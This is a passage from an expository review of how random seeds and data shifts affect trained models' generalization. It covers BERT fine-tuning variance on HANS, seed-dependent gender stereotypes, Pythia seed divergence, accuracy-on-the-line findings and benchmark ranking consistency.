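In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. On 9,815 held-out pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer for 93.1% of these sentence pairs.

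Most of that 1.2-point range could be noise. If two models give the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs, one can be right where the other is wrong on at most 6.9% of them. By the formula for noise variance in the previous section, independent errors would then produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points. The typical gap between the best and worst of 100 equally good models would be at most 0.9 points.

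McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a stress test for shortcuts. A model trained on MNLI can learn to predict that a premise implies any hypothesis built from the same words. This shortcut fails for the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows accuracy on five types of pair for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

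| Type of pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Premise with a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Premise with two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Premise in the passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The failure on the passive pairs looks structural, since every model got almost all of them wrong. The other four types show underspecification, because the results depended heavily on the run. Noise can't explain the spread in their scores, since independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points even with only 100 pairs of each type. The better models also didn't succeed by rejecting every inference, since all 100 models scored at least 93% on the pairs with shared words where the premise does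 imply the hypothesis.

Other researchers had already seen such variation on artificial tasks. In 2018 Weber and colleagues trained 50 models to replace symbols in a sequence. All exceeded 99% accuracy on the held-out test, but on one set of different inputs their accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of variation with ordinary English training data that nobody had designed to be ambiguous.

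They suggested that training can settle in many different places where the error is equally low, and that small chance differences decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later result by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low error connects their weights. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by whether they did relatively well or very badly on the pairs with shared words. The finding places the two kinds of model in separate regions of low error, but it doesn't explain why a particular run ends up in one region or the other.

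### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if someone repeated the pretraining too. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, a version with 340 million weights, five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each of the five on MNLI 20 times, which gave 100 models in five families.

On the matched test, whose pairs come from the same genres of text as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. On the mismatched test, which uses other genres, they scored between 83.8% and 84.7%. The researchers also tested the models on HANS and on stress tests by Naik and colleagues, some of which add spelling errors or meaningless phrases to the sentences. Results on most of these tests varied much more between models.

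To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, D'Amour and colleagues calculated an F statistic for each test:

F = variance between families / variance within families

The numerator is 20 times the variance of the five family averages, because each average covers 20 models. If the pretraining seed had no effect, F would average about 1 and would exceed 2.5 only about 5% of the time. The main text defines the ratio as above, and the p-values fit that definition, but the captions of the published tables invert it. Where a test by Naik and colleagues has matched and mismatched versions, the table gives the matched one.

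| Test | F for pretraining seed | Rank correlation with accuracy on the matched test |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 1.71 | – |
| MNLI, mismatched | 20.18 | 0.11 |
| HANS | 4.95 | 0.07 |
| Antonyms | 15.46 | 0.05 |
| Length mismatch | 4.83 | 0.33 |
| Negation | 19.62 | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 0.40 |
| Word overlap | 9.99 | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 0.18 |

The pretraining seed clearly affected performance on every stress test but had no clear effect on the matched test. Matched accuracy after fine-tuning would have given a developer little reason to prefer any of the five pretrained models, although they differed consistently in how well their fine-tuned versions handled misspelled sentences.

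A large F doesn't imply a large difference, however. F for the mismatched test is 20.18, but all the scores are within one percentage point of each other. The families differed consistently, but by amounts that few users would notice. Some of the difference may also be specific to the sentences in that test. Models from one pretraining tend to make the same mistakes, so a test set can happen to suit one family, and testing 20 fine-tunings on the same sentences doesn't average this out.

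For most stress tests, the correlation with matched accuracy was too weak to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were spelling errors and length mismatch, where matched accuracy gave some information about performance. The published intervals treat the 100 models as independent, but they are not, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The stress tests also correlated weakly with each other, except for pairs that test nearly the same thing. The matched and mismatched versions of the spelling test correlated at 0.8, and the negation and word overlap tests, which both add a meaningless phrase, correlated at 0.4 to 0.5. HANS correlated with the other tests at −0.1 to 0.2, so the models' order on HANS is almost unrelated to their order on misspelled sentences, as Jordan found for sketches and ObjectNet.

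Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated the exercise with more pretraining seeds. They pretrained the smaller BERT-Base 25 times and fine-tuned each version five times. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two models agreed on 93.6% of answers if they shared a pretraining run and on 90.1% if they did not. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Accuracy on those HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

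Retrained language models don't always perform equally well on the held-out test. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same. For BERT-Base, the standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points, which fell to 0.21 after subtracting noise. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between models thus account for about 7% of the observed variance for BERT-Base and 86% for BERT-Large. A developer who keeps the BERT-Large run with the best validation score would gain some accuracy. With BERT-Base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set. The narrow range on MNLI suggests that the 100 BERT-Large models of D'Amour and colleagues were not as unstable.

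### Gender stereotypes at equal accuracy

Seeds can also change whether a model relies on social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their five pretrained models, again 20 times each, to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". For each profession, they subtracted the similarity to the "man" sentence from the similarity to the "woman" sentence. For a model free of gender stereotypes, the difference would be about zero for every profession.

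Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in the American workforce ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. In a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed mattered nearly as much as changing the type. Accuracy predicted the strength of the stereotype poorly in both tasks, with rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08. A developer could therefore choose a less stereotyped model with little or no loss of accuracy.

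The five pretrained models already differed before fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on StereoSet, which asks a model to choose between a stereotyped, an unstereotyped and a nonsensical way to fill a gap in a text. Their overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which included models of different sizes and designs.

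Sellam and colleagues found similar variation among their 25 pretrainings. They tested pronoun resolution on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was fairly constant at about 62.6%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and employment statistics ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They trained five pronoun classifiers on each pretrained model and averaged the correlation for each pretraining. The 25 averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they ignored the pretraining seed and drew groups of five classifiers at random, the standard deviation fell to 0.05. They concluded that most of the variation came from pretraining. With 25 new classifiers for each of two pretrainings, the average correlations were 0.368 and 0.571.

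They also tried to reduce the stereotypes by continuing pretraining on text with gendered pronouns swapped. This lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261. But the corrected models' correlations still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a corrected model from one seed could easily be more stereotyped than an uncorrected model from another. A test that started from a single pretrained model could have exaggerated the benefit or missed it.

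Training on the altered text from the start seemed to help a little more, with an average of 0.192. This further improvement looked highly significant when the analysis allowed only for chance in the choice of seeds (p = 0.005), but not when it also allowed for the small sample of 60 occupations (p = 0.132). More seeds could not have solved this problem, because every model was tested on the same occupations.

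van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, are more sceptical about differences in measured bias. They also saw large variance between seeds on gender-bias benchmarks, but they suspect that it reflects small, poor-quality benchmarks and not real differences in bias. This could well be true of their own data. It is a weaker objection to the Winogender result, because fresh classifiers built on the same pretrained model tended to reproduce its score. They reproduced it on the same 60 occupations, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with a low score would be equally fair with other occupations or in another task.

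### Whether larger models agree more

Unlike BERT, most current language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Van der Wal and colleagues studied such models by extending Pythia, a public family trained on 300 billion tokens of English text. They trained nine new versions at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, giving ten seeds per size including the original. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers were 410-million-weight runs whose training error had suddenly jumped.

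The models' individual answers agreed much less. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the tests they highlight, κ between models with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four options and 25% chance agreement, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. Models with equal accuracy can therefore differ on many individual answers, as Jordan's image classifiers did.

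In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow this disagreement through training. They compared the probabilities that two models assign to the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p × log(p/q)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for one possible token, and the sum runs over all tokens. The measure is zero when the models make identical predictions.

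All the models begin with almost uniform predictions. Between about steps 16 and 256 they become very similar, because they all learn how common each token is and largely ignore the context. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they begin to use the context in different ways, and their predictions diverge sharply. During this phase every model gets closer to the true distribution of text while getting further from the other models. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest models hardly converge, and they finish training about as far apart as they began.

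This suggests that scale may reduce the effect of the seed, but the largest models here have only 410 million weights. The main test text also came from the same collection as the training text, so the result concerns agreement in distribution. However, Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Reconvergence was also uneven. Models agreed well on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but their predictions on rare tokens ended up further apart than before training. Models that agree on most ordinary text could therefore differ greatly on a stress test with unusual vocabulary.

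Experiments with larger models are expensive. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one by Madaan and colleagues, who trained ten models with 7 billion weights, each from a different random seed, but did not release the intermediate versions.

### A lottery over maps

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) avoided much of this expense by using very small models and an artificial world. They pretrained 278 transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Each had six layers, and the runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data.

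The artificial world contains 5,175 cities at fixed positions on a flat map. The pretraining text consists of geometric statements such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two numbered cities. The text never gives the coordinates of these cities, so a model has to infer their positions from the statements. Half of the training examples also introduce a few temporary places with explicit coordinates.

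Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The in-distribution test used new questions of the same kind. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from both groups, so a model needed one consistent map of the whole world to do well. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

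The final pretraining losses, which measure error in predicting the text, fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10, and Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing only if it exceeded 0.205. By that standard, 216 of the 278 models failed to generalize. Only 15 reached 0.30, and three of those reached 0.40.

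Pretraining loss correlated with accuracy on the mixed questions at −0.41, but it could not identify the best models. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best, about as many as a random choice of 27 would include. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each reached the same pretraining loss, and the resulting models' accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

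In-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.51. Yang and Park still call it a poor one, because many models that failed on mixed questions fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that succeeded. The median in-distribution accuracy was 0.89. The correlation also means that the models' in-distribution accuracies differed, so the experiment is not a pure case of underspecification.

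The in-distribution test became more useful when the researchers made fine-tuning harder by penalizing changes to the model's internal representation of the cities (the numbers that its fifth layer produces for them). In-distribution accuracy then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.67. A model that generalized had a 95% chance of scoring higher on the in-distribution test than one that did not. Under ordinary fine-tuning, a model with a poor map of the cities can apparently fit the examples by distorting that map. The penalty makes this difficult, so the model scores poorly even on familiar questions.

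### Separating the sources of chance

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions. This share is higher than it would be for a typical set of models, because they had chosen the seven to include very good and very bad ones. When they picked 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each ten times, the share was 73.6%. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds.

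The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the 0.205 threshold, one of which scored from 0.09 to 0.31. The two worst of the seven pretrained models never scored above 0.10, and the two best never scored below 0.31. The one model from the top group had a median of 0.39 over its 14 runs, slightly below the 0.40 that had placed it in that group. Some of the highest scores among the 278 models are therefore probably due in part to lucky fine-tuning runs.

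The pretraining seed controls both the starting weights and the order of the data. To separate the two, Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other, which required 90 new pretraining runs. A seed's original score did not predict how its starting weights performed with other data orders (r = −0.12), or how its data order performed with other starting weights (r = 0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, although the seeds it came from had originally scored 0.30 and 0.25.

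These results suggest that a good run depends on a particular combination of weights and data order. But with only ten seeds, the 95% interval around each correlation extends to at least 0.55, so the weights or the data order could still make a moderate separate contribution. Each combination also had only one pretraining run.

### Moving a map from one model to another

The correlations don't show that the maps cause the differences in accuracy. Yang and Park tested this in a separate version of the experiment that supplied the true coordinates to the network during training. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they supplied the coordinates of the wrong cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the improvement required the correct geometry and not just a consistent label for every city.

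They then tried to transfer a map from a good model, the teacher, to a poor one. They continued pretraining the poor model on ordinary text, but added a penalty equal to the squared distance between its fifth-layer numbers and the teacher's, and they kept the penalty during fine-tuning. Two poor models that had scored below 0.10 after ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.28 and 0.27 after this training.

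Training the poor models to imitate the teacher's predictions instead had no such effect. Their most likely next token matched the teacher's 83 to 84% of the time, up from 81%, but they still scored only 0.07 on mixed questions. This is useful evidence about underspecification because it shows that two models can become more alike in their answers to familiar text without becoming more alike in what they can learn from fine-tuning. The transfer was still only partial, since 0.28 is well below the teacher's level and far below 0.90. Yang and Park could not identify which property of a map makes it good.

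To see whether the result holds for real language models, they used the ten public seeds of Pythia at 160 million and 410 million weights. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on sentences stating which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. The fine-tuning data also included the question "in which country does X live?" for 240 of the people. The models were tested on the same question for the other 160, which required combining two facts they had learned separately.

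After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones. If the test has one question per person, noise alone could produce a gap between the best and worst of ten equally good models of up to about 11 points at the smaller models' accuracies and 12 at the larger models'. Noise could therefore explain the whole range for the smaller models, but the range for the larger ones is about twice as wide as noise would explain. Each model was fine-tuned only once, so some of the remaining spread may come from the fine-tuning seed.

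The evidence for transfer is stronger. The worst of the smaller models improved from 0.222 to 0.403 with a teacher's representation from a late layer, while a control that only held the model close to its own original representation reached 0.256. Across four fine-tuning seeds, every run with the teacher beat every control run. For the larger models, Yang and Park used late layers from two teachers to raise two poor models to between 0.47 and 0.56, and these scores mostly did not overlap with the controls. Early layers gave little or no improvement over the controls. In real language models too, then, what a model has learned internally during pretraining can affect how well it generalizes after fine-tuning, but this experiment covers only two small model sizes and one artificial task.

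The ranking of pretrained models also depended on the method of fine-tuning. Two of the ten larger models scored about 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning. When Yang and Park penalized changes to the models' representations, one became the best of the ten, at 0.48, and the other was the worst.

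## Collections of models that keep their order when the data change

Models that differ only in their random seed are about as similar as trained models can be. Developers more often choose between models of different designs and sizes, whose accuracy on ordinary test data may differ by tens of percentage points. The ranking of these models by accuracy is much more stable when the data change, and under some shifts it hardly changes.

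### Three thousand models and a line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The models also differed in size, training time, amount of training data and random seed. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the ordinary held-out test set. On many shifts, the points fell close to a line.

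The table shows some of their results. R² is the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. The satellite and wildlife photographs come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
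| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects | changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

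Miller and colleagues fitted these lines after converting each accuracy to its probit, the point on a standard normal distribution with that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend in plain percentages has to bend near the top, and the probit removes much of this bend. Like any increasing rescaling, the conversion doesn't change the models' order.

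A slope other than 1 means gaps between models grow or shrink on the probit scale, which is a scale interaction. Only departures from the line can change the order. The formula for reversed pairs in the trout section implies that about 2% of pairs change order at an R² of 0.996, and about 24% at an R² of 0.536. These figures are rough because accuracies in such a mixed collection may not be normally distributed. Each point was a single training run, so the scatter around the line includes the effect of the seed.

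### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Each case belongs to one of two classes, and its features are normally distributed around a mean of μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy whose probit is θ · μ / (σ|θ|). Now suppose a shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies σ by γ, and moves the mean a distance β in a random direction. The new probit is

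(α/γ) × old probit + β/(γσ) × c

where c is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the move. The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. Only the second can separate classifiers that tied before the shift, and with many features c is almost always close to zero. With 100,000 features, the number in the researchers' simulation, it would typically be about 0.003.

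For the same reason, a random shift left the two linear models in the section on polygenic scores nearly tied. Miller and colleagues make an exception for shifts chosen by an adversary who knows the classifiers. They also note that pretraining on other data might give a model information about the direction of the shift, which would put the model above the line.

Under the model, the line should hold if the shift keeps the pattern of correlations between features and break otherwise. R² was only 0.44 when the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 photographs, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This is good support for one part of the explanation, but Miller and colleagues still couldn't fully explain which shifts produce a line.

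### Exceptions

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images used to test tumour detection. The shifted test uses images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Much of this variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so the random seed can't be the only cause. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

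Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the line if they were then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning followed a different line, on which accuracy fell less between the original photographs and the new ones. One of these models could therefore score lower than a model trained on CIFAR-10 on the original test but higher on the new one.

Koh and colleagues built WILDS because they doubted that artificial shifts represent real ones. Its ten datasets include changes of hospital, camera, country and time, and the researchers chose only shifts that substantially reduced performance. Excluding two datasets, they found that variation between repeated training runs was similar on in-distribution data (2.0%) and out-of-distribution data (2.6%). D'Amour and colleagues had found that this variation increased more than twentyfold on some kinds of corrupted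 photographs.

The WILDS result shows that retrained models don't always diverge under a realistic shift. This may be because each training set covers several domains, such as different hospitals, so a feature that is useful in only one domain improves a model's performance less. But the models' ranks can change even when the spread of their scores stays similar. An average over datasets can also hide a large increase in variation on one of them.

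### How the line and the seed experiments can both be right

Correlations depend on how much the models differ to begin with. Suppose shifted accuracy rises by one point for each point of ordinary accuracy, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of e points. If ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of s points, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

With s = 10 and e = 2, the correlation is 0.98. If a developer considers only models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy, so that s is 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.05. The line and the scatter around it haven't changed. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

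For someone choosing between two models, the gap between them matters more than the correlation. With the same 2-point scatter, a model that leads by 5 points on the ordinary test has about a 4% chance of falling behind on the shifted one. The chance is 24% with a 2-point lead and 49% with a 0.1-point lead.

According to Miller and colleagues, earlier work by Taori and colleagues found a linear trend between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores across different ImageNet models, whereas Jordan found no significant correlation among 1,000 copies of ResNet-18. Jordan's copies had a true standard deviation of only 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.179 on ObjectNet. If they had followed a line with a slope of 1, the true correlation would have been about 0.19, which noise in the ImageNet scores would have reduced to about 0.05. Even with 1,000 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.06 to be statistically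 significant, so Jordan's result is what one would expect even if the line also holds for near-identical models.

Among more varied models, how much the seed matters depends on the shift. The accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs. That would still leave a correlation of 0.97 in a collection with s = 10. The 17-point spread that McCoy and colleagues found for BERT on sentences with swapped subject and object would reduce the correlation to 0.51. Choosing a model with much better ordinary accuracy would usually be safe for the pixelated photographs but not for the swapped sentences.

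### Better on the ordinary test, worse on the shifted one

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted data. These cases challenge the line more seriously than scatter around it does. The paper argues that earlier researchers had missed them because of the models they compared.

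Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17 and ten networks that the creators of the dataset had already trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten seeds and for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, as the number of epochs varied, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. This relationship disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only the models retrained for ten epochs. Those models had similar ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital, so they formed a vertical line on the plot, as in an earlier study.

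The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained 24,000 models with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. As ordinary accuracy increased over this wider range, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. They also tested five other datasets with ordinary training methods and ten seeds, and found inverse correlations of varying strength in four. One of the clearest was on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with altered backgrounds.

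Teney and colleagues call the cause misspecification, which corresponds to the structural failure described earlier, where a feature that helps in training misleads the model afterwards. In such cases, a developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy peaks would miss the version that does best on shifted data.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The inverse pattern among normally trained Camelyon17 models was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots. Successive epochs of one run also resemble each other, so thousands of points represent far fewer independent results. Teney and colleagues list McCoy's BERT models as a related case, but those models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, so they don't show an inverse correlation. The results on Waterbirds and the other datasets are stronger evidence, because the trade-off there was large and appeared with standard methods.

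Wrong training labels can also reverse the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs from the collection on which Miller and colleagues had found an R² of 0.984. They selected the training images so that the region predicted the label, and also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, the correlation was negative. It was positive when no labels were corrupted, and positive but weaker among models that had not fitted all the wrong labels, for example because their training stopped early.

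To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the task. Suppose a linear classifier accepts any case with a score above zero, and gives a weight of 0.1 to each of n irrelevant features. A shift lowers each of these features by 0.5 on average, with independent, normally distributed variation of standard deviation 1. The score of a case that scored 1 before the shift will fall by 0.05n on average. The classifier will almost never reject this case if n is 5, but will reject it 69% of the time if n is 25 and almost always if n is 100. Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind.

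This also explains why more data can make the problem worse. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets always improved ordinary accuracy but reduced shifted accuracy when some labels were wrong. At the same error rate, a larger set contains more wrong labels, and the model uses more irrelevant features to memorise them. The researchers created both the misleading correlation and the label errors, so their experiments show that these conditions can reverse the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but not how often developers encounter them.

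### Whether the usual benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks where models' accuracy on the original data correlates strongly and positively with their accuracy on shifted data don't contain a shift that makes misleading features harmful. This would explain why the correlation is so common even if models often rely on such features. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift does reveal this reliance, and show that the correlation should not appear when those conditions hold. They found it in most of the widely used datasets they checked.

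Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in one dataset already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to detect the tube. If most patients with a collapsed lung in another hospital's test images also have tubes, the model that does better on the first dataset will probably do better on the second. Neither test would measure how well the models work on patients who don't have a tube yet, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

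This argument limits what one can infer from Miller and colleagues' measurements but doesn't dispute them. The line is useful evidence about new photographs or later satellite images of the kinds they tested, but not evidence that models avoid shortcuts. A missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests well for shortcuts either, since noise or a shift too severe for any model could also remove the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the misleading correlation.

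When accuracy on shifted data is plotted against ordinary accuracy, the models can also follow a rising line on a whole benchmark but a falling one on part of its data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of the resulting subsets contained more than half of the test set. Suppose that for every 10-point rise in ordinary accuracy, accuracy falls by 2 points on 60% of the shifted examples and rises by 15 points on the rest. Accuracy on all the shifted examples together still rises by 4.8 points, so the overall plot slopes upwards.

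Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples in their subsets share meaningful features. Chance would not produce this, although any search through thousands of examples will find some that the better models happen to get wrong. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they also separated out the examples that models misclassified most, so as not to confuse difficult cases with misleading ones. In a hospital, a misleading subset might be patients for whom the model with the best overall score is the wrong choice.

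### Language models across several shifts

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether good performance on one shifted test predicts good performance on others. They used seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples of natural language inference from either MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested it on that dataset and seven others.

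All these scores tend to rise together as a model learns the task, so the researchers removed the effect of in-domain accuracy. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve that predicted the score from in-domain accuracy, then correlated the prediction errors of one test with those of another. With straight lines, the result is the partial correlation

(r₁₂ − r₁₀r₂₀) / √((1 − r₁₀²)(1 − r₂₀²))

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two shifted tests, and r₁₀ and r₂₀ are their correlations with the in-domain test. If r₁₂ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.9, the partial correlation is about −0.05. The two tests then have almost nothing in common beyond their relation to in-domain accuracy.

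Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same pair of tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. But these correlations compare points within a fine-tuning run, not finished models. Some of the sign changes may also be due to chance, because there were three runs per model and scores at neighbouring points are not independent.

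The final scores give more direct evidence of a rank reversal. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% in distribution and the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0%. On SciTail, a set of science questions turned into inference problems, OPT led 76.8% to 60.7%. On PAWS, which pairs sentences with similar wording, OLMo2 led 69.6% to 49.7%. Both gaps are several times larger than variation across three runs would explain, and the same reversal appeared after fine-tuning on MNLI. However, the two model families differ in much more than their random seeds, and the researchers could not rule out that some models saw parts of the test sets in pretraining.

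### Rankings after the same preparation

Unequal preparation could also explain why language models change order between benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may look better than another only because its developers gave it more training on the kind of task being tested. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same relevant examples before comparing them.

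Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without extra training, τ averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks (Zhang's 2026 post about the work), so about 24% of model pairs changed order between two benchmarks. After each model had received the same fine-tuning for a benchmark, the average rose to 0.76 (Papernotes' summary of the paper), which leaves about 12% of pairs in a different order.

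Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the table of scores nearly rank one, meaning that each score is close to the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. If every score were exactly such a product, and all the numbers were positive, the reaction norms would spread or converge but never cross. The remaining 12% of reversals are compatible with this if they mostly involve models with similar scores, because small departures from the product can reverse their order.

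*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) obtained similar agreement by using reinforcement learning at test time, without the benchmarks' training examples. Model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much better afterwards. Rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it already agreed, and still did afterwards.

Giving every model the same fine-tuning probably removes differences in familiarity that would otherwise look like differences in ability. But it also makes each benchmark familiar, so agreement between rankings afterwards doesn't show that the models would keep their order on a shift they hadn't been prepared for. The order may also depend on the fine-tuning method, since Yang and Park's pretrained models changed order when the method changed. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evaluation is still useful for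 judging deployment-ready models. A developer who plans to use a model without further training needs the ranking from before the fine-tuning, even though it is less consistent across benchmarks.

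## Breeders' measures applied to retrained models

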